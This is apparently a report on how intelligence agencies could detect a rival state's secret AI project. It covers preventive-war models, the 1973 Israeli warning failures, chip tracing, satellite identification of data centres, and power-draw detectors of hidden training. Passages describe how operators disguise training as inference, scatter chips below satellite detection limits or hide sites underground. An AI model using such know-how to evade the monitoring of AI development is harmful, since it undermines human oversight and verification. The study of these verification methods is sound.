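| 50% | 18% | 40% | 45% | 72% |
| 60% | 22% | 25% | 35% | 56% |
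| Above 70% | Never | Never | None | None |

Debs and Monteiro prove for the model in general that better detection reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. As the chance of detection rises from 30% to 60%, the rival invests more often because the state is less likely to attack when it receives no signal. Above 70%, the investment is too likely to be detected to be worth its cost.

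### Watching a rival's progress

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, instead model a situation in which everyone knows that the rival is trying to get the weapon but nobody knows when it will succeed. This is closer to the position of the United States and China, whose leading AI companies are open about their ambitions. Debs and Monteiro's model fits better when a project's purpose is in doubt, as in Arnold's example of the stockpiled chips.

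In Bas and Coe's model two states bargain over a stake worth 1 in every period. Let W be the watching state's chance of winning a war now and W′ its chance once the rival has the weapon. The watching state's own cost of war is c, and the two sides' costs add up to T. The chance that the rival gets the weapon in the next period is λ, and δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one. The watching state attacks if

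[δλ / (1 − δ)] × [(W − W′) − T] > 1 − W + c

The left side is the long-run loss from the shift in power, minus the costs of war that peace would avoid, multiplied by the probability of the shift. The right side is what the state gives up today by fighting when the rival could have conceded the whole stake to avoid war. Suppose W is 0.8, W′ is 0.4, each side's cost is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The state then attacks if λ is above about 8%. If the weapon would reduce W only to 0.65, the shift is smaller than the combined costs of war, and the state never attacks, even if it is certain the rival is about to succeed.

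When λ rises over time, the watching state puts off war and the losses it brings until the rival seems close to finishing. It may then miss its chance to attack if the rival gets lucky and finishes early. Bas and Coe suggest that this partly explains why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, since American officials expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer. Other accounts emphasize that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to one.

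In the model, a rival will claim to be making slow progress whether or not it is, so the watching state ignores any claim that it can't verify. Comprehensive inspections can change the watching state's view of the rival's progress.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) let the rival choose whether to run a programme. An earlier draft, *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, sets out the details. The programme has two stages, and the rival passes each by trial and error. In each period the watching state either learns the true stage or learns nothing. If the watching state would attack a programme that it knew had reached the second stage, it tolerates the programme at first. It attacks if it learns that the second stage has begun, or sometimes after enough consecutive periods without news.

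The state's suspicion grows even without new reports, and how fast it grows depends on which stage is harder. In one of the draft's examples, the rival has a 30% chance per period of passing the first stage and a 10% chance of passing the second. After five periods without news, the formula gives a 77% probability that the rival has reached the second stage. If the chance of passing the second stage is 50% instead, that probability never rises above 43%, because a rival that had reached it would probably have tested a weapon already.

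A state that attacks on suspicion alone is right about its rival's intentions but may be wrong about the rival's progress. If it is wrong, the draft calls the war "mistaken" because the state would have done better to wait, even though attacking was rational given what it knew. Mistaken wars are more likely when reports about the rival's stage of progress can be false.

Two assumptions make these models hard to apply to AI. In both of Bas and Coe's models, war settles the dispute for good, whereas an attack on a data centre may only delay the rival. The draft also assumes that everyone learns immediately when the rival succeeds, for example from a nuclear test, so the absence of a test is reassuring. An AI breakthrough may leave no such sign, so not seeing one would be less reassuring.

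### Whether better monitoring helps

In Debs and Monteiro's model, better monitoring makes war less likely. Bas and Coe agree that it reduces mistaken wars, because a well-informed state can wait with less risk, but they warn that it may encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their 2016 article, explains why. A state with good intelligence is more likely to catch a programme that has advanced, but also more likely to discover that a programme has not advanced and leave it alone. The programme can then succeed before the state looks again.

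Better monitoring can remove the need for an attack by supporting an agreement not to build the weapon. According to the draft, the two sides can sustain such an agreement only if the watching state is good enough at detecting cheating. Monitoring that only improves the timing of an attack may instead leave the rival freer to try to build the weapon.

The historical evidence fits the idea that states wait to attack until a rival seems close to a nuclear weapon. Chicago Policy Review reports that Bas and Coe used a dataset of 219 cases. In peacetime, states attacked in about 6% of the cases where estimates put the rival less than four years from a weapon, and in 1.9% of the cases where they put it further away. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group, but they usually held back even then. At these rates the data can contain no more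 than about 13 attacks, so the 6% figure is imprecise.

States have sometimes attacked nuclear programmes that were officially civilian. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes and notes that many of the targeted programmes were "peaceful" and under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Some of the targeted states may also have had military plans, so the label alone does not show that the attackers were mistaken.

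*Peaceful Uncertainty*, another model of power shifts, suggests that earlier models predict too many wars because they assume states can foresee how power will shift. In practice, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. If that is right, an official should be wary of taking an exact attack threshold from any of these equations.

### What one false alarm does to the next

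The rule for acting treats each alarm separately, but officials remember the last one. Israel's experience in 1973 is a standard example. According to the usual account, Egypt and Syria were about to attack in April and May, and Israel deterred them with measures that included partially mobilizing its reserves. An alarm that leads to deterrence can look exactly like a false alarm afterwards, because no attack follows in either case.

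By early October the signs were much stronger. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward near the Golan Heights, up from 250 six months before, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2 in May. Egypt had announced a large exercise along the Suez Canal from 1 to 7 October. Aryeh Shalev, a senior military intelligence officer, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and that the risk of war was low. He also reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

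Shalev's reminder suggests how the false alarm in spring could have weakened the warning in autumn. The false alarm had improved the reputation of the people who thought war unlikely. But being right in May was weak evidence of good judgement, because wars are rare and an analyst who predicted peace every month would nearly always be right.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), a journal article based on records of government and general staff meetings, disputes the first half of this story. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent in the spring, and that they mobilized reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. They were worried instead about the Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft that arrived in Egypt in April. Israeli intelligence had believed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel, and these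 aircraft made that possible. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. If the article is right, Israel's leaders had a fairly accurate long-range warning in the spring and ignored it when the time came. Shalev could still have used the quiet spring to reassure Meir, but the mobilization would no longer be an example of a costly response to a false alarm.

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, explains the surprise differently. Israel had secret eavesdropping devices in Egypt, and Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were sure that these would warn them of an attack. Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* reports his finding that the devices were switched off. One had fallen into Egyptian hands a few months earlier, and officials had limited the use of the others to avoid exposing them. Meir and Dayan treated the silence as evidence of peace,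 but its likelihood ratio was 1, because the devices would have been silent whether or not Egypt was about to attack.

The day before the Yom Kippur War, five of the six senior Israeli military intelligence analysts for Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know this. The chief of staff, David Elazar, still put the regular army on high alert that day and reinforced the front line. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes this as a clear approach to managing risk. Elazar could act on weaker evidence than a preventive attack would have required, because putting soldiers on alert unnecessarily would have done Israel far less harm than starting a war.

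## Reading chips, data centres and electricity use

An agency that has defined a breakthrough still needs evidence about a project it can't visit. It can start with hardware, because a large AI project needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. Analysts can count the chips that manufacturers have sold, find the buildings that house them, estimate each building's power from its cooling equipment, and convert that power into computing capacity. They then have to infer what the computers are doing. Independent researchers have become fairly good at measuring large American sites, but they often can't tell who is using them or for what purpose, which are the main facts an alarm depends on.

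### Counting the chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the parts that go into them. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because so few companies are involved, total production is easier to estimate than the output of an ordinary industry.

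Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how states could enforce limits on AI, use these totals and expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

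Analysts can use such a limit to reject some alarms. If a supposed project would need two million chips and the rival can't have more than one million, the alarm is false, whatever the buildings look like. But a million chips would be enough for a very large project, so the limit rules out few alarms at present.

A chip count also doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them, since owners often rent them out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. But they are describing an agreement under which inspectors locate the existing chips and then make sure nobody moves or smuggles them. An agency watching an uncooperative rival has no such inspectors, and every smuggled chip makes its count less accurate.

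### Finding the buildings

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find data centres by starting with company announcements, news reports, social media and older databases, and then looking at satellite images. In one case, newspaper reports placed some Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

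Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. The method needs some adjustment abroad. In China, for example, the substation is often in its own building, though the cables are still visible.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier, its estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss obscure sites, and that data centres under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing.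 A secret foreign project would probably not appear in the sources that Epoch AI searches first.

How small a site can satellites detect? Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Below that size, the cooling equipment soon looks like what any hotel has:

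| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

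A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and a 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

The 10 MW figure is based on a test of one program, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and Clymer labelled the smallest a small university cluster. If these were the only sites below 10 MW, the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Cooling equipment gives some independent support for a limit near 10 MW, because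 cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the classifier found. With a perfect score on ten sites, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With a perfect score on a hundred, it would be at least 97%. They also give no false-positive rate, so readers can't calculate how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag across a whole country.

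They acknowledge that only one open analysis supports the 10 MW figure. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they think an agency can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

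Satellite detection depends mainly on seeing cooling fans outside a building, but some data centres above 10 MW have no obvious ones, even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI notes that the standard Amazon Web Services building lacks them, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat per square metre.

### From fans to computing capacity

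Once they have found a building, Epoch AI's researchers count its cooling units and the fans on each. They have specifications for hundreds of cooling products, from which they estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The power available to the computers is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. The researchers estimate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google, and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information about the site.

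At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This almost exactly matched the capacity stated in a permit. Judging by product specifications, the true cooling capacity of a site can be as high as twice the model's estimate or as low as half of it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These comparisons probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers tuned it using the same reference data.

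Misidentifying a data centre's equipment can cause a large error in the estimate of its power use. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They knew this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later found the mistake. An analyst who already suspected a secret giant project might have been less likely to doubt the estimate.

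For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW for the power of each building, and it settled on 147 MW. Some of the sources were direct reports of the site's power capacity. A rival running a secret project would not publish such reports, so an agency might have to estimate power from the cooling fans alone.

Researchers next use the power estimate to work out the number of chips. When they don't know which chips a building contains, they infer the type from what its owner was buying one quarter before it opened. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. This method works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases are fairly well documented, but is much less reliable for an unknown owner or smuggled chips.

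Suppose analysts estimate that a foreign building has 100 MW of IT power. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the building would hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range is 71,000 to 140,000. If the chips might also be older ones that do half as much work per watt, the lower end falls to about 36,000. Even a competent measurement of the building would therefore leave its computing capacity uncertain by more than a factor of three.

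The chip count and the building estimates can seem to confirm each other independently when one is partly based on the other. Epoch AI bases its figure for the chips owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on its own study of xAI's data centres. If it then used that figure to check the data centre estimates, the two would agree even if both were wrong. This is a common-source error, as when two agencies rely on the same forged message. Epoch AI avoids it by using only the independent parts of its chip data, but an agency that buys both datasets might not notice that they overlap.

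### Buildings without chips

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building can support. Companies normally have no reason to leave expensive halls empty, so in the United States this capacity is a reasonable guide to how much computing is taking place. Export controls may have made it a less reliable guide in China.

Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, has plans for nearly 90 data centres. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, a Romanian summary of CNN reporting, describes block after block of huge facilities, some new and some still under construction. It adds that American restrictions limit China's access to the advanced chips they need.

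One of them is the Galaxy Campus of Envision Group, a Chinese green technology company. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the campus began operating on 6 August, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and room for a million graphics processing units, the type of chip used for most AI work. If the company's figures are right, the campus could hold nearly all of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China, though that count may be out of date and the two figures may cover different kinds of chip. Even so, an analyst who added up the planned capacity of all the sites in Ulanqab would credit China with far more computing than it probably has.

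Thermal images can help distinguish a running data centre from an empty one, because a running one gives off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras to see when a site starts operating. A foreign agency would need access to the rival's airspace to do the same, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse it.

### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

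Even a correct estimate of a building's capacity doesn't show what the building is used for, as in Arnold's example of the Chinese cloud service. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes that the same AI data centre may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often can't find out who uses a site, because AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon and keep the arrangements secret.

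A data centre's electricity use is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use more by day than at night. Many sites that have nothing to do with AI show a similar pattern to data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest can draw 500 MW, as much as a very large AI data centre.

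Suppose a country has 1,000 innocent sites with large, steady power use and one secret AI project. An agency's method always detects the real project but wrongly flags 2% of the innocent sites. It will flag 21 sites, 20 of them innocent, so each flagged site has about a 5% chance of being the project.

If a second method had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would remove nearly all of the 20 false positives, and the chance that a site flagged by both was the real project would rise to about 71%. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent. A building that looks ordinary may draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. But a cryptocurrency mine may have both large cooling units and a steady load. If both methods flag half of the 20 false positives for this reason, about ten remain after the second check, and the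 chance that a site flagged by both is the real project is only 9%.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes one statistical model for separating AI data centres from others. The model scores sites by features such as power capacity, server rack density and the use of liquid cooling. The researchers treat the scores as a screen for finding more evidence, not as a firm classification. One reason for caution is that they had confirmed examples of AI data centres but none of non-AI data centres, since a site with no public evidence of AI may not have disclosed it. Without confirmed non-AI sites, it is hard to measure how often a method wrongly identifies a site as an AI data centre.

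Even if analysts identified every AI data centre correctly, they might not know which one held the rival's most advanced project. The rival may have dozens of data centres that run chatbots and translate documents, and its most advanced project may occupy one floor of one building. A flagged site is therefore less likely to hold that project than to hold AI chips.

### What power draw can reveal

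An agency that could measure a building's electricity use closely might be able to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. When developers train a large model, thousands of chips usually work in step. Each processes part of the data, they exchange results, and the program updates the model before the next round begins. The power draw rises and falls with each round. Inference usually has no such rhythm because requests arrive at different times.

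*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether this rhythm in power use reveals a secret training run in a facility whose operator claims it does only inference. The detector searches a power record for the most probable repeating pattern, even if its timing drifts. The paper reports that the detector found the hidden training despite many attempts to disguise it, and that only varying the real amount of work in each round weakened the detector.

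*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes another experiment, on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Researchers recorded the chip's power draw 10 million times a second, using a sensor that measures the current in a cable. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The moment when the chip updated the model was especially easy to recognize.

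The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They hardened the detector against some of the disguises and tested it on one that it had not seen. The detector caught the training at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises, but less often for the fourth. An operator who found a disguise like the fourth would keep using it, so the average detection rate across all four is a poor guide to how the detector would do against a determined state.

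These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024. They thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a state was trying to cheat, but that it might become feasible if the operator temporarily shared its code, which would give inspectors correctly labelled examples. The new experiments suggest that inspectors could classify the work with less help from the operator. However, these are still experiments, and a real data centre runs many jobs at once.

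A foreign agency would struggle to use either method because both need an instrument on the power supply. It would have to recruit an insider, hack a meter or persuade the rival to accept inspection. Satellites can't record a chip's power draw. An agency might more easily steal an electricity bill, but the monthly total would show the scale of the site without showing how its power use rises and falls.

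Total electricity use could at least put an upper limit on estimates of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) says it is an open question how tight that limit can be when an operator is trying to hide computation, and derives a conservative upper bound. Like a chip count, such a bound would be useful for rejecting alarms, but it would not show what the computation was for.

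An agency that could recognize training would also miss much of what Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. AI systems doing research are finished models that read papers, write code and plan experiments. This is inference, and its power draw might look like that of a service answering customers. Their experiments might show up as training, but commercial laboratories train models all the time. The agency could classify every chip in a building correctly and still mistake automated research for a popular chatbot, or the reverse.

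### Smaller and more scattered projects

Satellite detection is most useful if a breakthrough needs one enormous site. Developers have had good reason to build such sites, because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, and distance slows the exchange. Newer methods require less data exchange. In the newsletter *Import AI 398*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a Google DeepMind technique that trains models across distant data centres while using network capacity about 100 times more efficiently. Distributed training breaks the assumption, which Clark notes is common in AI policy, that governments can control AI by monitoring large data centres.

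Scher and Thiergart consider sites of about 5,000 chips that together carry out one large training run. At 1 kW per chip, each site would draw around 5 MW, below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. An analyst who found three of them in satellite images would have no obvious reason to connect such minor data centres.

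Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large sites while frontier training is legal, and to scatter their chips only if an agreement prohibits it. The threat of sabotage or bombing would give developers much the same reason to scatter them. Adopting MAIM might therefore make rival states' projects harder to see and weaken the intelligence it relies on.

Better algorithms make a data centre's size a less reliable guide to its capability, even when all the computing is at a single site. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves every year. It would take 12,500 after three years, which satellites would probably still detect, and 6,250 after four, which they might not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hardware progress to have a similar effect, because newer chips fit the same computing into a smaller building.

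This argument applies best to a state that wants to reach a known level of capability. A state trying to get ahead has a reason to use all the computing it can find, however efficient its algorithms are, because its rivals have efficient algorithms too. An agency is therefore more likely to see a large site if the rival is seeking a decisive lead than if it is only trying to catch up. Even then, the site would look much like those of commercial companies, which also want to get ahead.

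### Beijing Military City

China is building a military complex of about 1,500 acres south-west of Beijing, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* gives the usual interpretation, that it will replace the army's existing command centre in the Western Hills. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits the newsletter China-Russia Report, has suggested that the complex could also hide a data centre for developing AGI.

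Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, gives several reasons for suspecting this. Military secrecy would explain heavy security and give China a cover story. There are signs of underground construction, which satellites can't see into. The site is far larger than the roughly 92-acre campus Meta plans in Louisiana, and it could expand. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster also argues that developers would prefer one huge campus to scattered sites because moving data between sites causes delays, although the distributed methods Clark describes have made this less important.

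All of this shows that the complex could contain an AI data centre, but it is weak evidence that it does, because a secure command centre would also have guards, underground rooms and plenty of land. Webster admits that his "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and he presents the idea as a possibility and as his personal opinion. The article's picture of excavators at the site came from ChatGPT, so it is not evidence either.

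But he then adds that if the Chinese Communist Party had a covert AGI programme, it would try to conceal any evidence. This is true, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that there is no data centre, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of hiding. If visible and missing cooling towers both supported the suspicion, no observation could count against it.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that the complex hides an AI data centre, and that a data centre there would have a 60% chance of leaving no public trace. If the complex is only a command centre, there will be no trace of a data centre. Finding nothing then lowers the probability from 5% to about 3%. Even if the rival were certain to conceal a data centre perfectly, finding nothing would leave the probability at 5% and could not raise it.

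China has easier ways to keep an AI project secret than digging under a command centre. It is openly building enormous data centres in Ulanqab, and a military project could rent or take over part of one. The agency would see the building in satellite images but would not know that anything inside had changed.

An agency could make Webster's suggestion testable by writing down, before it looks, what it expects to find. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw around 100 MW and release nearly all of it as heat. If the lake absorbed much of that heat, it should be warmer in winter than similar lakes nearby. The site would need power lines or a power station much larger than a command centre requires, and many chips would have to be missing from the count elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, though someone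 would have to place them near the site and damping could hide the vibrations. If the agency searched properly for these signs and found none, it should lower its estimate.

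## Reading published research, released models and lab behaviour

Chips and buildings show how much computing a rival could do, but not what its researchers have achieved. For that, an agency can start with evidence that needs no spies: the papers researchers publish, the models their companies release, and the way those companies and their government treat staff and secrets. It can also study cyberattacks that nobody has explained. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation that competes with the alarming one:

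| Sign | Alarming explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers stop publishing | They have joined a secret state project | Their company is protecting trade secrets |
| A laboratory hires many leading researchers | It needs them to finish a breakthrough | It has money and is trying to catch up |
| Researchers need permission to travel | The state is guarding a decisive result | The state fears losing staff and commercial secrets |
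| A rival's model suddenly ranks near the top | The rival's research has leapt ahead | The model learned from foreign models, or competitors are about to release better ones |
| A cyberattack goes beyond known tools | A rival state is using a new AI system | Criminals are responsible, or a company's test went wrong |

### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign science journals. He had helped discover spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits by itself, so he looked for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must be building a bomb, and that the Soviet Union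 should start its own project.

Flerov was right about the Allies. American physicists had agreed to withhold their papers on fission, and the Manhattan Project began that year. But the war had also moved many physicists to radar and other military work, which could have stopped the papers even without a bomb project. If Flerov started with a 10% probability of a bomb project, and the papers would stop 95% of the time with a project and 30% of the time with the war alone, their absence would have raised the probability to about 26%. That is enough to justify starting research, as he asked, but an attack would require a much higher probability.

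The Soviet government also had evidence from spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. An archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, gives both the scientists' urging and the intelligence reports as reasons why Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The intelligence reports were independent confirmation, because a spy's report and a gap in the journals would not be wrong for the same reason.

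### The German bomb

Flerov's reasoning worked less well for Germany, which had a secret uranium programme but never came close to a bomb. Allied scientists overestimated that programme because they judged it by its scientists. Otto Hahn had helped to discover fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's most admired physicists, had stayed in Germany. Many scientists on the Allied project were refugees who knew these men and respected their ability. They concluded that Germany must have a strong project and might be ahead.

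Some evidence pointed the other way. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes Heisenberg's later complaint that German interest in atomic physics between 1933 and 1939 was "negligibly small" compared with that in other countries. He seems to have meant government funding. He had reasons to make excuses after the war, but a state's spending on a field is still a useful check on an estimate based on talent.

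The Allies acted on their fears. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed equipment at Vemork for making heavy water, which the Germans wanted for a reactor. American bombers attacked the plant that November. The Allies could accept weak evidence for these attacks because they were already at war with Germany, but the same evidence would have been a poor reason to start a war.

The Alsos mission, an American-led team that followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The Germans had not even built a working reactor, which the Americans had done in December 1942. Hardly anyone left the Manhattan Project because of this news. One who did, the physicist Joseph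 Rotblat, had joined only because he feared a German bomb.

The scientists correctly judged what Germany's physicists could do, but wrongly assumed they were doing it. An analyst could make the same mistake with a list of brilliant AI researchers.

### Secrecy, travel and hiring

Flerov's method is harder to apply to AI, because companies have many reasons to keep quiet. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. A Chinese company that stopped publishing might also have commercial reasons. Silence would be more informative if it covered one narrow subject, began suddenly at several competing companies, and included researchers who had previously published a lot.

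Published papers are better evidence of researchers' interests than of their progress. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) used public sources to describe work at some 30 Chinese organizations and built a prototype "watchboard" to track them. One entry concerns Alibaba's research academy, which announced a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) in June 2021 and said it aimed to make the model the world's leading AGI model. Five months later the academy had a model with ten trillion parameters. An analyst who looked only at stated ambitions and model size could have raised an alarm in 2021, but no decisive Chinese advantage followed.

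Hannas and his co-authors acknowledge that no metrics exist for progress towards advanced AI, and that they may have missed an important development at a provincial laboratory. They also looked beyond language models, to brain-inspired research and brain-computer interfaces. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes another route, in which AI systems learn from real-world data across a whole city. Rankings of language models would not show progress of this kind.

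In May 2026 China began requiring some AI staff at private companies to get approval before going abroad. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the rules cover founders, researchers and executives at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose people for their strategic value, not their seniority or employer. The rules have strong ordinary explanations, though they resemble how a state might treat scientists on a secret weapons project. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, interprets them as a way to protect trade secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* attributes earlier warnings against travel to the United States to fears that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property,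 and that foreign governments would detain executives for diplomatic leverage.

The restrictions also fit a general policy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that new Chinese investment rules took effect on 1 July, limiting how companies may send technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry would impose much the same rules whether or not one company had made a breakthrough, so the likelihood ratio for these rules is close to 1. Changes to the list of restricted people might be more useful. If officials suddenly added twenty specialists in one technique from five companies, an analyst would have reason to find out what those people had in common.

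A burst of hiring is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that a company is behind. Meta recruited leading researchers from its competitors in 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed users. A better sign of a secret project would be experts leaving many employers for one place without saying what they would do there, as American physicists did when they moved to Los Alamos in 1943.

### DeepSeek-R1

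On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published a paper explaining its training. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors sold its shares, fearing that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought.

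American officials were surprised too. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* reports that Trump called the release a wake-up call. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence agencies were "caught off guard". He said they had been doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had little penetration of Chinese technology companies.

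Analysts could have learned a good deal from public sources. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model, R1, in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. The report put V3's training cost at about $5.6 million, the figure that later alarmed investors.

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training V3, about $5.58 million, by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the final training. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, and also the cost of buying the chips, paying staff and turning V3 into R1. Many people compared it with the entire budgets of American companies, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

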